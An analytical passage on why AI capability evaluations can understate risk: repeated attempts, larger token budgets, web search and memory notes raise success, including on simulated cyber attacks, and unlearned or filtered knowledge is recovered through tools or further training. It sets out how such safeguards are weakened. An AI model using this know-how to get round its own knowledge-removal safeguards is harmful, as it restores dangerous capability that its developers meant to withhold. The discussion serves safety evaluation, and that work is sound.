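In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues at AISI tested how much feedback helps models that can retry a task. They let six models, released between May 2025 and March 2026, submit up to 999 answers to each task. In half of the runs, the software told the model whether each answer was right. In the other half, it only confirmed that it had saved the answer. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of hard academic questions, resubmitting raised the success rate by 25.2 percentage points with feedback and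 by 9.3 without it. On SWE-Bench Pro, a set of software engineering tasks, the gains were 16.0 and 12.7 points. The gap is presumably smaller there because a model can test its code by running it.

McFadyen and colleagues counted a run as successful if any of its submissions was right, so even the gains without feedback depend on somebody recognising the right answer among them. When they counted only the first or last submission, success rates fell on most benchmarks.

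### Mistakes that every attempt shares

The calculation with three tries per step assumed that the tries fail independently. Suppose instead that a tenth of the mistakes come from a cause that all three tries share, such as an ambiguous instruction or a falsehood the model learned in training. The 100-step task then succeeds 88% of the time instead of 97%. If the tries share half of their mistakes, it succeeds 60% of the time. If they share all of them, voting doesn't help, and the success rate returns to 37%.

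Survey statisticians estimate this loss with a formula. If the errors of n votes have an average correlation of r, the votes carry about as much information as n/(1 + (n − 1)r) independent ones, which never exceeds 1/r. Bay and Yearick cite Kohli's analysis of nine different AI models acting as judges. Their errors had an average correlation of about 0.39, so the nine judges were worth only about two independent votes.

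When one model attempts the same problem many times, each attempt is equally hard. Bay and Yearick compared five separate batches of attempts and found that a problem's success rate hardly changed from batch to batch. The attempts behaved like tosses of a biased coin, with a different bias for each problem. Coverage, the share of problems solved at least once, therefore rises quickly at first, as the model solves the easy problems, and then more slowly.

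If success rates are spread evenly between 0% and 100%, for example, the average is 50%, but the share of problems still unsolved after k attempts is 1/(k + 1). After nine attempts, 10% remain unsolved, compared with 0.2% if every problem had a 50% success rate. Halving the unsolved share then takes about ten more attempts, whereas with equal success rates it would take one.

Repeated attempts can make up for unreliability, but not for the complete lack of an ability that a route requires. Some tasks may have a success rate of zero. A model that lacks a necessary fact, and can't derive or guess it, will fail however many times it tries. *What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify* (Singh and Singh, 2026) describes data published with *Large Language Monkeys* (Brown et al., 2024), in which Llama-3-70B made 10,000 attempts at each of 140 programming-contest problems and never solved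 87 of them.

Testers can't establish that p is zero by counting failures. After n failures in a row, where n is large, they can say with 95% confidence only that p is below about 3/n. If p were that high, another n attempts would have about a 95% chance of producing at least one success. Shorter series set a looser limit, and five failures in a row rule out only success rates above 45%. To claim that the model can never succeed, testers need to explain why it fails, for instance because it has no access to the necessary information.

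Coverage also includes lucky guesses. In one set of mathematics questions that Dragoi and colleagues used, the test answers had only 30 possible values, and a model with 8,192 attempts per question answered every question correctly at least once. They object that this reflects chance more than reasoning. That is a fair criticism of coverage as a measure of reasoning, but an attacker with a verifier can use a correct answer even if it was a guess. When there are few possible answers and the attacker has enough tries to test them all, finding the right one requires no reasoning.

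Reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers often raises a model's single-attempt success rate, yet the trained model may solve fewer problems than the original when both get many attempts. Zhou (2026), in *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary*, argues that the loss falls on problems the original model rarely solves. If it solves a problem 1% of the time and training draws eight attempts at once, 92% of those groups contain no success to reinforce. Meanwhile, training on other problems makes the model more confident in its usual answers, and the rare solution can disappear. A test with one attempt per task would rank the trained model as more capable, although the original might be more useful to an attacker who can make many attempts and check the results.

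### Failures that end the series

An intruder who sets off an alarm may not get another chance. Suppose that each failure ends the series with probability d, and let S be the chance of ever succeeding, with no limit on the number of attempts. An attempt succeeds with probability p. With probability (1 − p)(1 − d), it fails but leaves the attacker free to start again with the same chance S as before. So S = p + (1 − p)(1 − d)S, which gives

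S = p/(p + d − pd)

If each attempt has a 30% chance of success (p = 0.3) and each failure has a 50% chance of preventing further attempts (d = 0.5), the chance of ever succeeding is only 46%, even with no limit on the number of attempts. If failures never prevented another attempt, five attempts would give an 83% chance of at least one success.

| Chance that a failure ends the series (d) | Chance of ever succeeding at p = 0.01 | Chance of ever succeeding at p = 0.3 |
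|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% |
| 0.001 | 91% | 99.8% |
| 0.01 | 50% | 98% |
| 0.1 | 9% | 81% |
| 0.5 | 2% | 46% |
| 1 | 1% | 30% |

A 10% risk of being stopped after each failure modestly lowers the chance of success for the attacker with p = 0.3 but is nearly decisive against the one with p = 0.01. When p and d are both small, S is roughly p/(p + d), so the attacker's chances depend on how likely an attempt is to succeed relative to how likely it is to end the series.

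A success rate of 0.3 is realistic for an AI model attacking a small network without defenders. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, from May 2026, reports results on The Last Ones, a simulated 32-step corporate network attack that would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. GPT-5.5 completed it in 3 of 10 attempts, and a late version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in 6 of 10. Mythos Preview was also the first model to complete a second range, Cooling Tower, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts.

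The simulated networks had no active defenders, and the models started with access to them. A failed attempt therefore used up only tokens, so d was zero. On a defended network, d would be higher and p would presumably be lower, but the size of these changes can't be estimated from these tests. The sample is also very small, since three successes in ten attempts are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%.

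Attackers can practise on their own copy of the target's software, where nobody is watching, and approach the real target only once the attack works. They can also spread their attempts over thousands of targets, so that an alarm at one doesn't stop the rest. Neither method works as well in a laboratory, where a failed attempt uses up materials and time and may injure the person making it.

An attacker who gets only one chance needs a model that succeeds reliably, and reliable success can be much rarer than coverage suggests. Dragoi and colleagues tested a 7-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems unlike those they used for training. Before any extra training, it solved 14.9% of the problems at least a fifth of the time, but only 1.1% at least four-fifths of the time.

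### Longer runs

A model can also use more computation within a single attempt to explore, notice a mistake and go back. *Test-time compute* is the computation a trained model uses on a task, usually counted in tokens, the fragments of text the model reads and writes. In a long attempt, the model can learn from what it has already tried, but its earlier mistakes also carry over into later steps. Parallel attempts each start afresh, so the model can't use what it learned in one to improve another.

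AISI tested ten models released between April 2025 and April 2026 on 71 narrow cyber tasks that each require finding and exploiting a weakness in a self-contained system. Each model ran five times per task, with up to 50 million tokens per run. The model received a signal when it succeeded, and a summary replaced the older part of the run when the history became too long. Success rates rose steadily with the token budget. About 8% of the tasks were solved only with budgets of 10 million tokens or more.

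An attacker can easily afford these budgets. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, an earlier study with the security company Irregular, found that a run with a 50-million-token limit cost around $10 on average and less than $60 at most. It also found that each doubling of the budget raised the success rate by about the same number of percentage points, so each further gain of this size costs twice as much as the one before.

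AISI also expressed the effect as a time horizon, the length of task that a model completes 80% of the time. Task length is measured by how long a human expert would need. For the leading models, raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens lengthened the horizon from roughly 2 hours to 14 hours. The estimated trend over the past year was also about 60% steeper at the larger budget, because newer models make better use of extra tokens.

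The 14-hour figure is less certain than the direction of the change. In May, AISI's longest narrow task took an expert 12 hours and only six tasks took eight hours or more, so unless AISI has since added longer ones, the estimate is longer than any task it tested. The evidence that small token budgets hide ability on long tasks is stronger. AISI found that the number of tokens an agent needs grows with the time a skilled person would take, from thousands for one minute of human work to millions for an hour and billions for a week. A fixed budget therefore cuts off the longest tasks first. No model completed The Last Ones with a budget below 30 million tokens, so a test that stopped at 10 million would have made every model look incapable of it. Any stated limit on a model's ability should therefore specify the token budget at which it holds.

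Long runs don't help on every task. On HealthBench, where a model grades answers in medical conversations against doctors' criteria, scores levelled off early, and raising the budget from 16,000 to 10 million tokens added 0.3 points. On FrontierMath, which contains research-level mathematics problems, going from 1 million to 10 million tokens added 11.7 percentage points on average, although with only 12 problems this figure is imprecise. McFadyen and colleagues can't say whether the models lacked the medical knowledge, whether the grader could no longer distinguish between good answers, or whether a different harness would have helped.

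McFadyen and colleagues reanalysed their runs to compare one long run with ten parallel runs that each had a tenth of the budget. They counted a HealthBench answer as a success if it scored above a fixed threshold. The rate of getting at least one success rose from 50% with the long run to 78% with the ten short ones. On Humanity's Last Exam it rose from 42% to 61%. The average gain was only 3 to 6 percentage points on FrontierMath and two software benchmarks, where a short run often lacks the tokens to finish the work. To benefit from any of these gains, someone would have to pick out the good answers, which is harder for medical advice than for code.

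Splitting the budget also helped newer models less. On FrontierMath, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 all did worse with ten short runs than with one long one, even though one success in ten was enough to count. The analysis didn't include cyber tasks, so it can't show which approach would work better for an attacker.

At very large budgets, starting afresh may again become the better choice. *When Agents Slow Down* (2026) tested four agent systems on four benchmarks, with budgets from 100,000 to 100 million tokens per run. It compared solutions in pairs and converted the results into Elo ratings, the chess rating system, where a lead of 400 points means winning ten times as often as losing. The best of ten independent attempts has exactly this lead over a single attempt, because the best of all 11 solutions is ten times as likely to be among the ten. Long runs kept improving, but at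 the largest budgets a tenfold increase in tokens gained less than 400 points. Ten times as many independent attempts would therefore have gained more, if someone could choose the best result.

Li and colleagues found less benefit from long runs than AISI did, partly because the two scored answers differently. When agents tried to stop, Li and colleagues made them continue, and accuracy rose for a while and then levelled off or fell. Agents with larger budgets often failed individual tasks they had solved with smaller ones. AISI's method credits a right answer even if the model later abandons it, which makes sense for an attacker who can see that an exploit has worked. Li and colleagues' results are a better guide to harms where the user cannot tell whether an answer is right and has to rely on the agent's final one.

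Extra test-time compute can also partly make up for using a weaker model. *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, from MIRI, a research institute concerned with risks from advanced AI, estimates that a model trained with a tenth of the compute needs about 25 times as much test-time compute to perform as well. MIRI adds that this substitution works better on easier tasks, and that models with more training compute still score higher when test-time compute is equal. A limit on the size of training runs would therefore hold back someone with a small budget, or a long and difficult task, more than someone who can afford 25 times the test-time compute.

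### What a few attempts can rule out

Testers can rarely make as many attempts as an attacker could, so they want to make a few attempts at each task and extrapolate. Singh and Singh proved that such extrapolation has a limit that adding more tasks cannot overcome.

Suppose a benchmark has thousands of tasks and a model gets two attempts at each. It fails twice on 82% of the tasks, succeeds once on 16% and succeeds twice on 2%. Half of the tasks might be impossible for the model, with each of the others solved on 20% of attempts. Or every task could be possible, with four-fifths of them solved on 5% of attempts and the remaining fifth on 30%. Both possibilities fit these results. With 100 attempts per task, however, the model would solve 50% of the benchmark in the first case and 99.5% in the second.

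A test with two attempts per task can measure only the averages of p and p² across tasks, where p is the success rate on a task. In general, n attempts per task measure the first n *moments* of the distribution of p, which are the averages of p, p² and so on up to pⁿ. The share of tasks still unsolved after k attempts is the average of (1 − p)^k. Expanding this gives powers of p up to p^k, so when k is larger than n, the share depends on moments that the test hasn't measured. Adding tasks makes the estimates of the first n moments more precise, but measuring higher moments requires more attempts per task.

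Singh and Singh used the data from Brown and colleagues to test how much this matters in practice. For each of four combinations of model and benchmark, they calculated the range of failure rates at 1,000 attempts that would be consistent with the results of 16 attempts per problem. They then compared that range with the failure rate implied by the full 10,000 attempts.

| Benchmark and model | Failure rate at 1,000 attempts, judging from 16 | Highest divided by lowest | Failure rate from the full data |
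|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, Llama-3-8B | 0.09% to 16.8% | 183 | 6.7% |
| MATH, Llama-3-70B | 0.003% to 7.6% | 2,612 | 3.1% |
| GSM8K (school mathematics), Llama-3-70B | 0.21% to 0.48% | 2.2 | 0.21% |
| CodeContests (programming), Llama-3-70B | 50.3% to 77.5% | 1.5 | 71.3% |

For a safety argument, the factor of 1.5 on CodeContests is more troubling than the largest factor, which is on MATH. Llama-3-70B might fail on 7.6% of the MATH problems or on almost none, but it solves at least 92% of them either way. On CodeContests, the model could solve anywhere from 22.5% to 49.7% of the problems, and a judgment about danger could easily depend on that difference.

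With 64 attempts per problem, most of the uncertainty disappeared. The highest and lowest failure rates on MATH differed by about 3%, and the ranges on the other two benchmarks shrank nearly to zero. This result is encouraging, but Singh and Singh chose the four cases deliberately and don't claim they are typical. Their calculation also leaves out the sampling error that a real benchmark of about a hundred problems would add.

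A test with few attempts per task sets a minimum on the share of tasks a model will still fail with more attempts. If a share R of all tasks remains unsolved after n attempts, at least R^(k/n) will remain unsolved after a larger number k. This minimum is of little use for ruling out a danger. If a model fails on 95% of tasks after 16 attempts, the guaranteed minimum after 1,000 attempts is only 4% of all tasks.

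A more detailed forecast requires assumptions about how success rates vary across problems. Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*, assume that the rates follow a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1. They fit the curve to the results and use more of their test attempts on the hardest problems, which are the most informative about success when k, the number of attempts, is large. Their forecasts were closer to the results of actual repeated attempts than those of earlier methods.

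Singh and Singh tried a forecast of this type, based on 64 attempts per problem. On CodeContests, it predicted that the model would solve 28% of problems within 1,000 attempts. Their estimate was 32% when they treated the never-solved problems as very hard instead of impossible. On GSM8K, the forecast failure rate was at least 85 times too low, but the true rate was so small that this hardly changed the predicted coverage. Errors of this size would often be tolerable, but the CodeContests forecast underestimated what the model could do, which is the dangerous direction.

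Kazdan and colleagues also assume in their forecasts that each attempt is independent and has the same chance of success. An attacker who reads the error message and adjusts the next attempt could therefore succeed much sooner than forecast.

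## Search and tools in place of knowledge

If a model doesn't know a fact and can't derive or guess it, more attempts won't help, but looking it up will. Many leading models now come with web search, and anyone who downloads an open-weight model can connect it to a search engine or a folder of papers. A low score on a knowledge test is evidence only about what the model remembers. To show that the model can't find the information either, a developer would also have to show that it fails when it can search.

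### From a missing fact to an answer

Looking something up takes five steps. The daughter who goes to the party by bus has to:

1. notice the gap (she doesn't know when the bus leaves);
2. form a query (she searches for the right line and direction);
3. find a source (a timetable);
4. judge it (the timetable is this year's);
5. apply it (she gets to the stop on time).

A language model goes through the same steps, whether it searches the web, a database or notes that it saved earlier. Let q be the chance that the first four steps succeed, so that the model has the right passage in front of it, and let u be its accuracy when it has that passage. Its *closed-book* accuracy, b, is how often it answers correctly from memory or by guessing. If a failed search leaves the model no worse off than before, then

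accuracy = q·u + (1 − q)·b

On questions with four options, a model that knows nothing about the subject has b = 0.25. With q = 0.8 and u = 0.9, its accuracy is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.77. A better-informed model with b = 0.6 and the same search skills reaches 0.84. Search narrows the gap between the two models from 35 percentage points to 7, because memory matters only in the fifth of cases where the search fails.

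A seven-point gap can still matter on a long task. If a task needs ten independent answers and all of them must be right, the informed model finishes it 17% of the time and the ignorant one 7%. But if both models can recognise a failed search and make up to three independent searches per question, q rises to 0.992 and their chances of finishing become 34% and 33%.

These figures assume that removing a model's knowledge lowers only b, which is probably too simple. Someone who knows a subject also writes better queries and spots bad sources more easily, so q and u may fall as well. If each of the four steps works 95% of the time, q is about 0.81. If the model notices only half of its gaps and the other three steps still work 95% of the time, q falls to about 0.43.

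A bad source can also make a model less accurate than having no source. Suppose the informed model finds the right passage for 40% of the questions, but for 50% it relies on a wrong one, which cuts its accuracy on those questions to 10%. It then gets 47% of all the questions right, compared with 60% from memory. Computational tools carry the same risk, as the faulty programs in Huang and colleagues' planning experiment showed.

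### Models that never read the biology

An *open-book* test supplies the relevant passage along with the question. This makes q equal to 1, so the test measures u alone. Comparing open-book and closed-book scores is most informative when researchers know what text the model was trained on, and the surest way to know that is to train the model themselves.

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2026) trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. They trained one on ordinary text and others on the same text with much of the weapons-related biology filtered out. They compiled a list of 6,178 technical terms from papers on the subject and flagged every document that contained at least two of them. The stricter filter removed all flagged documents, which made up about 8% of documents in the main training text and 9% in the higher-quality text used for the last stage of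 training. A milder version used a small language model to check the flagged documents in the last stage and kept those it classified as harmless, so it removed only about 5% of documents there. Even the version of the filter that used the most computation added less than 1% to the computation needed for training.

O'Brien and colleagues tested the models on WMDP-Bio, a set of four-option questions about biology that is close to weapons-related knowledge but harmless in itself. In one format, the model saw all four options, and in the other, it rated each answer separately, without seeing the alternatives. The table also gives scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. Guessing would score about 25% in every column.

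| Training text | WMDP-Bio, options visible | WMDP-Bio, answers rated separately | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 43.0% | 36.3% | 44.9% |
| Milder filter | 34.0% | 26.8% | 44.8% |
| Stricter filter | 35.4% | 24.4% | 43.2% |

The filters removed roughly half of the unfiltered model's advantage over guessing in the first format and most or all of it in the second, with little loss of general knowledge. But that advantage was small to begin with, at 18 points in the first format and 11 in the second. A much larger model might work out some of the missing facts from the biology that the filters left in, and O'Brien and colleagues call for tests of filtering on models of other sizes.

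O'Brien and colleagues trained the filtered models for another 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens of papers on the filtered subject. The models' scores rose but stayed below the unfiltered model's, whereas other researchers had undone earlier safeguards within several hundred steps or fewer. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that 300 million tokens isn't very much, and that anyone able to retrain a model could easily train it for longer. They think good training text may be harder to get. The WMDP datasets and tests cost more than $200,000 to make, even though their subject matter is fairly harmless.

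Filtering was much less effective in the open-book test. O'Brien and colleagues had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write 1,000 multiple-choice questions, each based on the abstract of a biology paper. EleutherAI, the non-profit group that led the project, reports in its blog post *Deep Ignorance* that the filtered model scored close to chance without the abstract and close to the unfiltered model's level with it. EleutherAI compares the open-book condition to a search that always returns the right passage, with nothing misleading or contradictory in it. It suggests the small remaining gap may exist because models do best when they can combine memory with the text in front of them.

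The open-book scores were high partly because Claude was instructed to write questions that a non-expert would find trivial with the abstract to hand. The result therefore shows that a filtered model can find the answer in an unfamiliar abstract. This is a much easier form of step 5 than using the abstract to solve a practical problem, but it still defeats an argument that the model can't answer such questions because nobody taught it the subject.

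O'Brien and colleagues raise the objection that anyone who can give a model a search tool could use the tool directly, so the model may add little. This is fair when the user needs a single fact, but weaker when a task requires hundreds of searches, because a model can read and compare far more papers than most people have time for.

A company that keeps its model on its own servers could even benefit from the open-book result. It could filter sensitive biology out of the training text, put it in a separate database, and let only trusted users connect the model to that database. The model would then be useful to a vaccine researcher without having the same knowledge in every other conversation. This would not restrict access to papers that anyone can find on the web.

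Filtering also seems to suit some abilities better than others. Other researchers who filtered toxic text found that their models sometimes became easier to push into bad behaviour. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise facts found in a small share of documents, but not for general tendencies, which don't depend on such facts. A model presumably learns to write queries and judge sources from all kinds of text, so filtering would be a poor way to remove those skills.

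### Disrupting the use of information

Filtering lowers b and leaves u almost unchanged. *Circuit breaking*, a technique that developers apply after training, can lower u as well. The developer adds small sets of adjustable weights at several layers of the model and trains these weights on examples of harmful and harmless text. This training pushes the model's internal activity (the numbers it computes as it reads) in a direction unrelated to the original one when the text is harmful, and keeps that activity as it was when the text is harmless.

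Circuit breaking scrambles the model's processing whenever it deals with the restricted subject, whether the information comes from memory or from the prompt. In the open-book test, filtered models that also had circuit breaking tended to get the questions wrong even when the prompt contained the answer.

Circuit breaking withstands further training less well than filtering does, because the original knowledge is still in the model. Even training on unrelated encyclopaedia text can quickly bring it back. The same training did not change the filtered models' scores, since they had no hidden knowledge to recover. The two methods therefore complement each other. Filtering makes the lack of knowledge last, while circuit breaking interferes with information that arrives from outside. In the earlier example with four capabilities, combining them is an attempt to deny recall and search together,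 which would be a blocking set. None of the defences that O'Brien and colleagues tested, alone or together, withstood a combination of attacks.

### Unlearned models with tools

Retraining a model from scratch every time a developer wants to remove some knowledge is too expensive, so *unlearning* methods adjust a finished model to stop it from producing that knowledge. Zhang, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Dilemma of Unlearning for Large Language Models*, found across six such methods that much of the knowledge was suppressed but still in the model. A low closed-book score after unlearning may therefore understate even what the model itself remembers.

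*Forgotten in Weights, Recovered by Tools* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, August 2026) reports what happens when an unlearned model gets tools such as web search. The tests were RWKU, which covers facts about famous people, and the part of MUSE that covers the Harry Potter books. Scores run from 0 to 100, and a higher score means the model reproduced more of what it was supposed to forget. The unlearning method in the table below trains the model to treat the unwanted answers as bad.

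| Test and model | Original, no tools | Original, with tools | Unlearned, no tools | Unlearned, with tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RWKU, Qwen-3-4B | 57.7 | 74.6 | 44.6 | 68.6 |
| MUSE Books, Qwen-3-4B | 37.9 | 43.3 | 9.7 | 29.8 |
| MUSE Books, Qwen-2.5-7B | 17.7 | 34.9 | 10.0 | 32.9 |

On RWKU, tools raised the original model's score from 57.7 to 74.6 and the unlearned model's from 44.6 to 68.6, which is higher than the original scored without tools. On MUSE, tools helped the unlearned 4-billion-parameter model recover about 70% of the performance it had lost. The unlearned 7-billion-parameter model did much better with tools than it had without them before unlearning.

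The retrieval formula can be used to estimate roughly how often search worked, q. If unlearning lowers only b, then giving tools to both the original and unlearned models should multiply the gap between their scores by 1 − q. On RWKU the gap shrank from 13.1 points to 6.0, and on MUSE, for the same model, from 28.2 to 13.5. Both results imply a q of a little over one half. For the larger model, the gap shrank from 7.7 to 2.0 points, which implies a q of about 0.74. These estimates are crude because the scores aren't simple accuracies and the two models didn't search equally often. Chen and colleagues found that unlearning generally made models more likely to use tools on questions about the forgotten subject, so it apparently helped them with the first step, noticing that they lacked the knowledge.

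Famous people and Harry Potter are among the easiest subjects to look up, so q would probably be lower for specialised or sensitive material. However, these models were small, and leading models are likely to search better, which would raise q.

Search adds less when a model already knows most of what it could find. In the formula, the gain from searching is q(u − b), which shrinks as b approaches u. This may be one reason OpenAI's correction for web search lowered GPT-6 Astra's older biology score by only 2.4 points. Refusals could also explain the small drop, since a model that declines a question gains nothing from search.

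Chen and colleagues then tried to train the unlearned models not to search for information about the forgotten subject. In simulated environments with tools, they rewarded the models for declining to answer questions about the subject and penalised them for searching for the answers. They also rewarded correct answers to other questions so that the models would not stop using tools altogether. With tools, the unlearned model's RWKU score fell from 68.6 to 47.5, close to the 44.6 it had scored without them. Its score on related facts that it was meant to keep also fell, from 60.6 to 55.8.

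After this training, the model could still use a search engine but was only less likely to do so for certain purposes. A safety case that relied on this training would therefore be a trustworthiness argument, not an inability argument. Whoever downloads the model chooses its tools and prompts, and Chen and colleagues warn that the training may not carry over to tools unlike those in the simulation.

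### When using the information is the point

Some developers want a model to still be able to use information it has unlearned when a user supplies it. A company might have to remove a customer's records or a copyrighted chapter from a model's memory, but the customer or a reader with a copy of the book may still want help with the text. Peng, Afshar and colleagues (2026), in *Forget to Know, Remember to Use*, first released in October 2025, call this ability contextual utility and treat its loss as damage.

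Researchers tested six unlearning methods on two models, using invented author biographies that the models could have learned only from the researchers' training data. After unlearning, they asked the models questions about the biographies, with the answer included in the prompt. On Gemma-2B-IT, the methods reduced performance by 15.5% to 100%. In one case, the prompt included a sentence about an author's childhood in Kuwait, but the model only repeated a meaningless syllable.

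To prevent this, Peng and colleagues added a term to the training objective that keeps the model's answers close to the original model's whenever the prompt contains the information. Averaged over three methods, open-book scores (on a scale from 0 to 1) rose from 0.54 to 0.98 on Gemma-2B-IT and from 0.62 to 0.97 on Qwen3-8B, while closed-book scores changed by only 0.02 or 0.03. A developer can thus lower the model's own knowledge (b) while almost completely restoring its ability to use information it is given (u). This benefits customers, but it gives no protection against someone who searches for dangerous information.

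The choice of unlearning method probably explains much of the difference between Peng and colleagues' results and those of Chen and colleagues, whose unlearned models used outside information quite well. The method behind Peng and colleagues' worst-looking example disturbs the model's internal activity, much as circuit breaking does, and it scored below 0.05 even with the answer in the prompt. The method in Chen and colleagues' table preserved more of the ability to use information in the prompt when Peng and colleagues tested it. Safety evaluators can therefore learn little from a claim that a model has "unlearned" a subject until someone has also tested the model with outside information available.

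### What a search can't supply

Some information isn't published anywhere, such as a company's secret manufacturing process or a result that a laboratory withholds because it is dangerous. For these facts q is zero, and b is usually no better than guessing, because the model's training text came largely from the same public sources. Secrecy can therefore block both recall and search, while filtering removes papers from the training text but leaves them on the web. However, a capable model might derive the secret from published work, and a user who already has it, such as a state laboratory, can paste it into the prompt.

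Other information is missing from written sources because nobody thinks to record it. The daughter could find the right timetable and still miss her bus because drivers on that road stop only for people who wave. Laboratory work depends heavily on such tacit knowledge, including how a sample should look halfway through a procedure and which small deviations are harmless. A search may turn up some of it in videos or forum posts, but a reader may still struggle to recognise it at the bench. The trial with 153 participants illustrates that help with text doesn't guarantee success in a laboratory.

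The third limit is not knowing what to ask. If the daughter has forgotten that Monday is a public holiday, she won't look for the holiday timetable, however good she is at searching. Recognising that you can't answer a question is easier than realising there is a question to ask. All three studies with open books or tools gave the models their questions, so they didn't test the harder skill.

A model's own knowledge may matter most in deciding what to search for. Someone who knows a field roughly can list what might go wrong and look up each item, but people don't know to search for a problem they have never heard of. Filtering could therefore hold a model back more on a long, open-ended task than the open-book scores suggest. The effect would be smaller if the user knew the field, or if a single review article listed the usual problems. None of these studies measured this effect.

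### What multiple-choice questions leave out

A score on WMDP-Bio can mislead even about what a model knows. O'Brien and colleagues found that always choosing the longest option answers 46% of the full set correctly. Three larger models that saw only the answer options scored between 50% and 55%. They therefore dropped the 405 questions that all three models had guessed correctly and used the remaining 868 for tests in which the model sees the options.

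O'Brien and colleagues saw signs of the same problem when they tried to strengthen the filter by adding false biology to the training text. The additions did not convincingly improve the filter and often raised the filtered models' scores, even though false statements shouldn't teach a model true facts. The researchers suspect that text resembling biology helped the models exploit patterns in the questions.

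The filter may also suit this test unusually well, because its list of terms came from the WMDP collection of papers, some of which were also the basis for the test questions. Weapons-related knowledge that appears in different kinds of documents, in other languages or under other terms might get past the filter without affecting the score.

Even a perfect knowledge test would be a long way from measuring harm. Each WMDP-Bio question states the problem, gives four possible answers and requires one fact. A person attempting something dangerous would have to identify the problem, find a solution without a list of options, combine it with many others and make the result work physically. A model could score highly and be little use for these tasks, or score at chance and still be useful because it searches well, reads images or runs specialised software, none of which WMDP-Bio tests. A more direct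 comparison would give filtered and unfiltered models the same search tools and the same harmless, open-ended laboratory problem, and count how often people working with each succeed.

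## Written notes and managed context in place of memory

A search engine can find what other people have written down, but some of the information a long task needs only comes up during the work. An agent that has spent six hours inside an unfamiliar computer network needs to know which machines it has already tried and which password worked. A person would remember this, but a language model can't for long without help. If notes can take the place of memory, a developer can't rely on that limit to conclude that the model is incapable of harm that takes weeks of connected work.

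### What a model forgets

A model can process only as much text at once as fits in its *context window*, which has to hold its instructions, the history of the task and its own reasoning. *Benchmarks as Software* (Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) lists 13 models with windows of 200,000 to 1 million tokens. AISI estimates that an agent uses millions of tokens on work that takes a skilled person an hour, so even the largest of these windows can overflow on such a task.

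The model's weights don't change while it works, so it retains nothing of a piece of text that has left its context window. An agent on a long task is therefore like a series of equally skilled temps who each work one shift and know only what the previous one left in writing.

A larger context window postpones the problem, but models don't use all parts of a long window equally well. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of agents on long tasks, reports that models use information near the beginning or end of the window more reliably than information in the middle.

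### Writing, storing, selecting and reloading

Guo, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *From Question Answering to Task Completion*, describe one part of the harness that decides what goes into the window and another that keeps information outside it. Between them, the model and the harness run a loop of four steps, and each step can go wrong in its own way:

1. **Write.** The model or the harness records something. The note may leave out the important fact or get it wrong.
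2. **Store.** The note stays outside the window. A later note may overwrite it, or the harness may delete it to save space.
3. **Select.** The model or the harness chooses which notes to load. It may miss the right one or pick one that only looks relevant.
4. **Reload.** The chosen text goes back into the window. It may arrive too late, or the model may ignore or misread it.

Which notes an agent loads can matter more than how much text it loads. *MemArbiter* (2026) gave agents only 500 tokens of notes at a time and compared ways of choosing them. Its own method completed 82.8% of tasks, against 61.9% for the best of the simpler methods. Giving the simpler methods more tokens brought only modest gains.

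Irrelevant notes make useful ones harder to retrieve. In *Selective Memory Retention for Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Reddy (2026) filled a store with 75% irrelevant records and measured the share of the top five results that was useful. That share fell from 20.2% to 12.4% for a store that kept everything, and from 15.8% to 3.8% for one that kept only the latest 50 records. It hardly changed for a store that scored its records and deleted the worst, and the agent using that store still completed 97 of 100 tasks.

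How much saved notes help depends partly on when they are reloaded. In *Remember When It Matters* (2026), a second model keeps a bank of notes and decides when to remind the working model of them. Showing the working model the whole bank at every step helped, but less than selective reminders did. Compared with no help, reminders from a model without a bank improved results on telecom tasks but worsened them on airline tasks.

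### Summaries, files and searchable stores

A *running summary* replaces the older part of the history with a shorter account. When the context window fills again, the model summarises that account along with whatever has happened since. A *file* holds text that stays the same until someone edits it. A *searchable store* holds many records and returns the ones that best match a query. Several agents can share a file or a store and use it as a message board.

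Suppose an agent sorting out a company's accounts learns at the start that one supplier writes dates with the month first, and needs this fact only at the end, after 24 summaries of its context. If each summary keeps the fact with probability 0.95, the fact survives all 24 with probability 0.95²⁴, or 29%. If writing the fact to a file and reading it once at the end works 95% of the time, each summary would have to keep the fact 99.8% of the time to be as reliable.

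The calculation treats every fact as equally easy to lose. If half of all facts are so obviously important that every summary keeps them, and the other half survive each summary 90% of the time, the average is still 95% per summary, but 54% of the facts survive all 24. A summary is therefore more likely to keep the goal of a task than a detail that seems unimportant until the end. *The Horizon Gap* cites a system called ACON, whose developers found that generic summaries drop details needed later.

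The file has a weakness too, because the agent has to know to look there. If only the running summary mentions the file, that mention can drop out of the summary just as the fact could. The harness can prevent this by listing the files in every prompt, which uses a few tokens.

*ActiveMem* (2026) describes a trade-off between raw logs and summaries. Raw logs preserve the details of what an agent did, but they fill the context window and clutter search results. Summaries are compact but lose the details of procedures.

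Whether an agent does better with retrieved pieces of the stored record or with notes written by a model depends on how much text it can load. *FlexA-Mem* (2026) tested recall of facts from long conversations. With 4,000 tokens, retrieving pieces of the record beat A-Mem, which relies on model-written notes, by 25.9%. With 32,000 tokens, A-Mem was slightly ahead, at 88.6% to 85.7%.

In a second test, the researchers fixed their code and predictions before running agents on 147 new tasks. Agents using the researchers' memory, limited to 4,000 tokens, did about as well as agents given their full history. On these tasks, at least, a small, well-chosen set of notes could replace a much longer record.

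Some information is best kept as data that a program can use directly. The winning entry in ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Milestone Prize #1* used a small open-source model to play puzzle games. The entry turned each game's state into variables in a Python program, so the model could look up a value or compute with it instead of finding it in a description.

### The same model with and without memory

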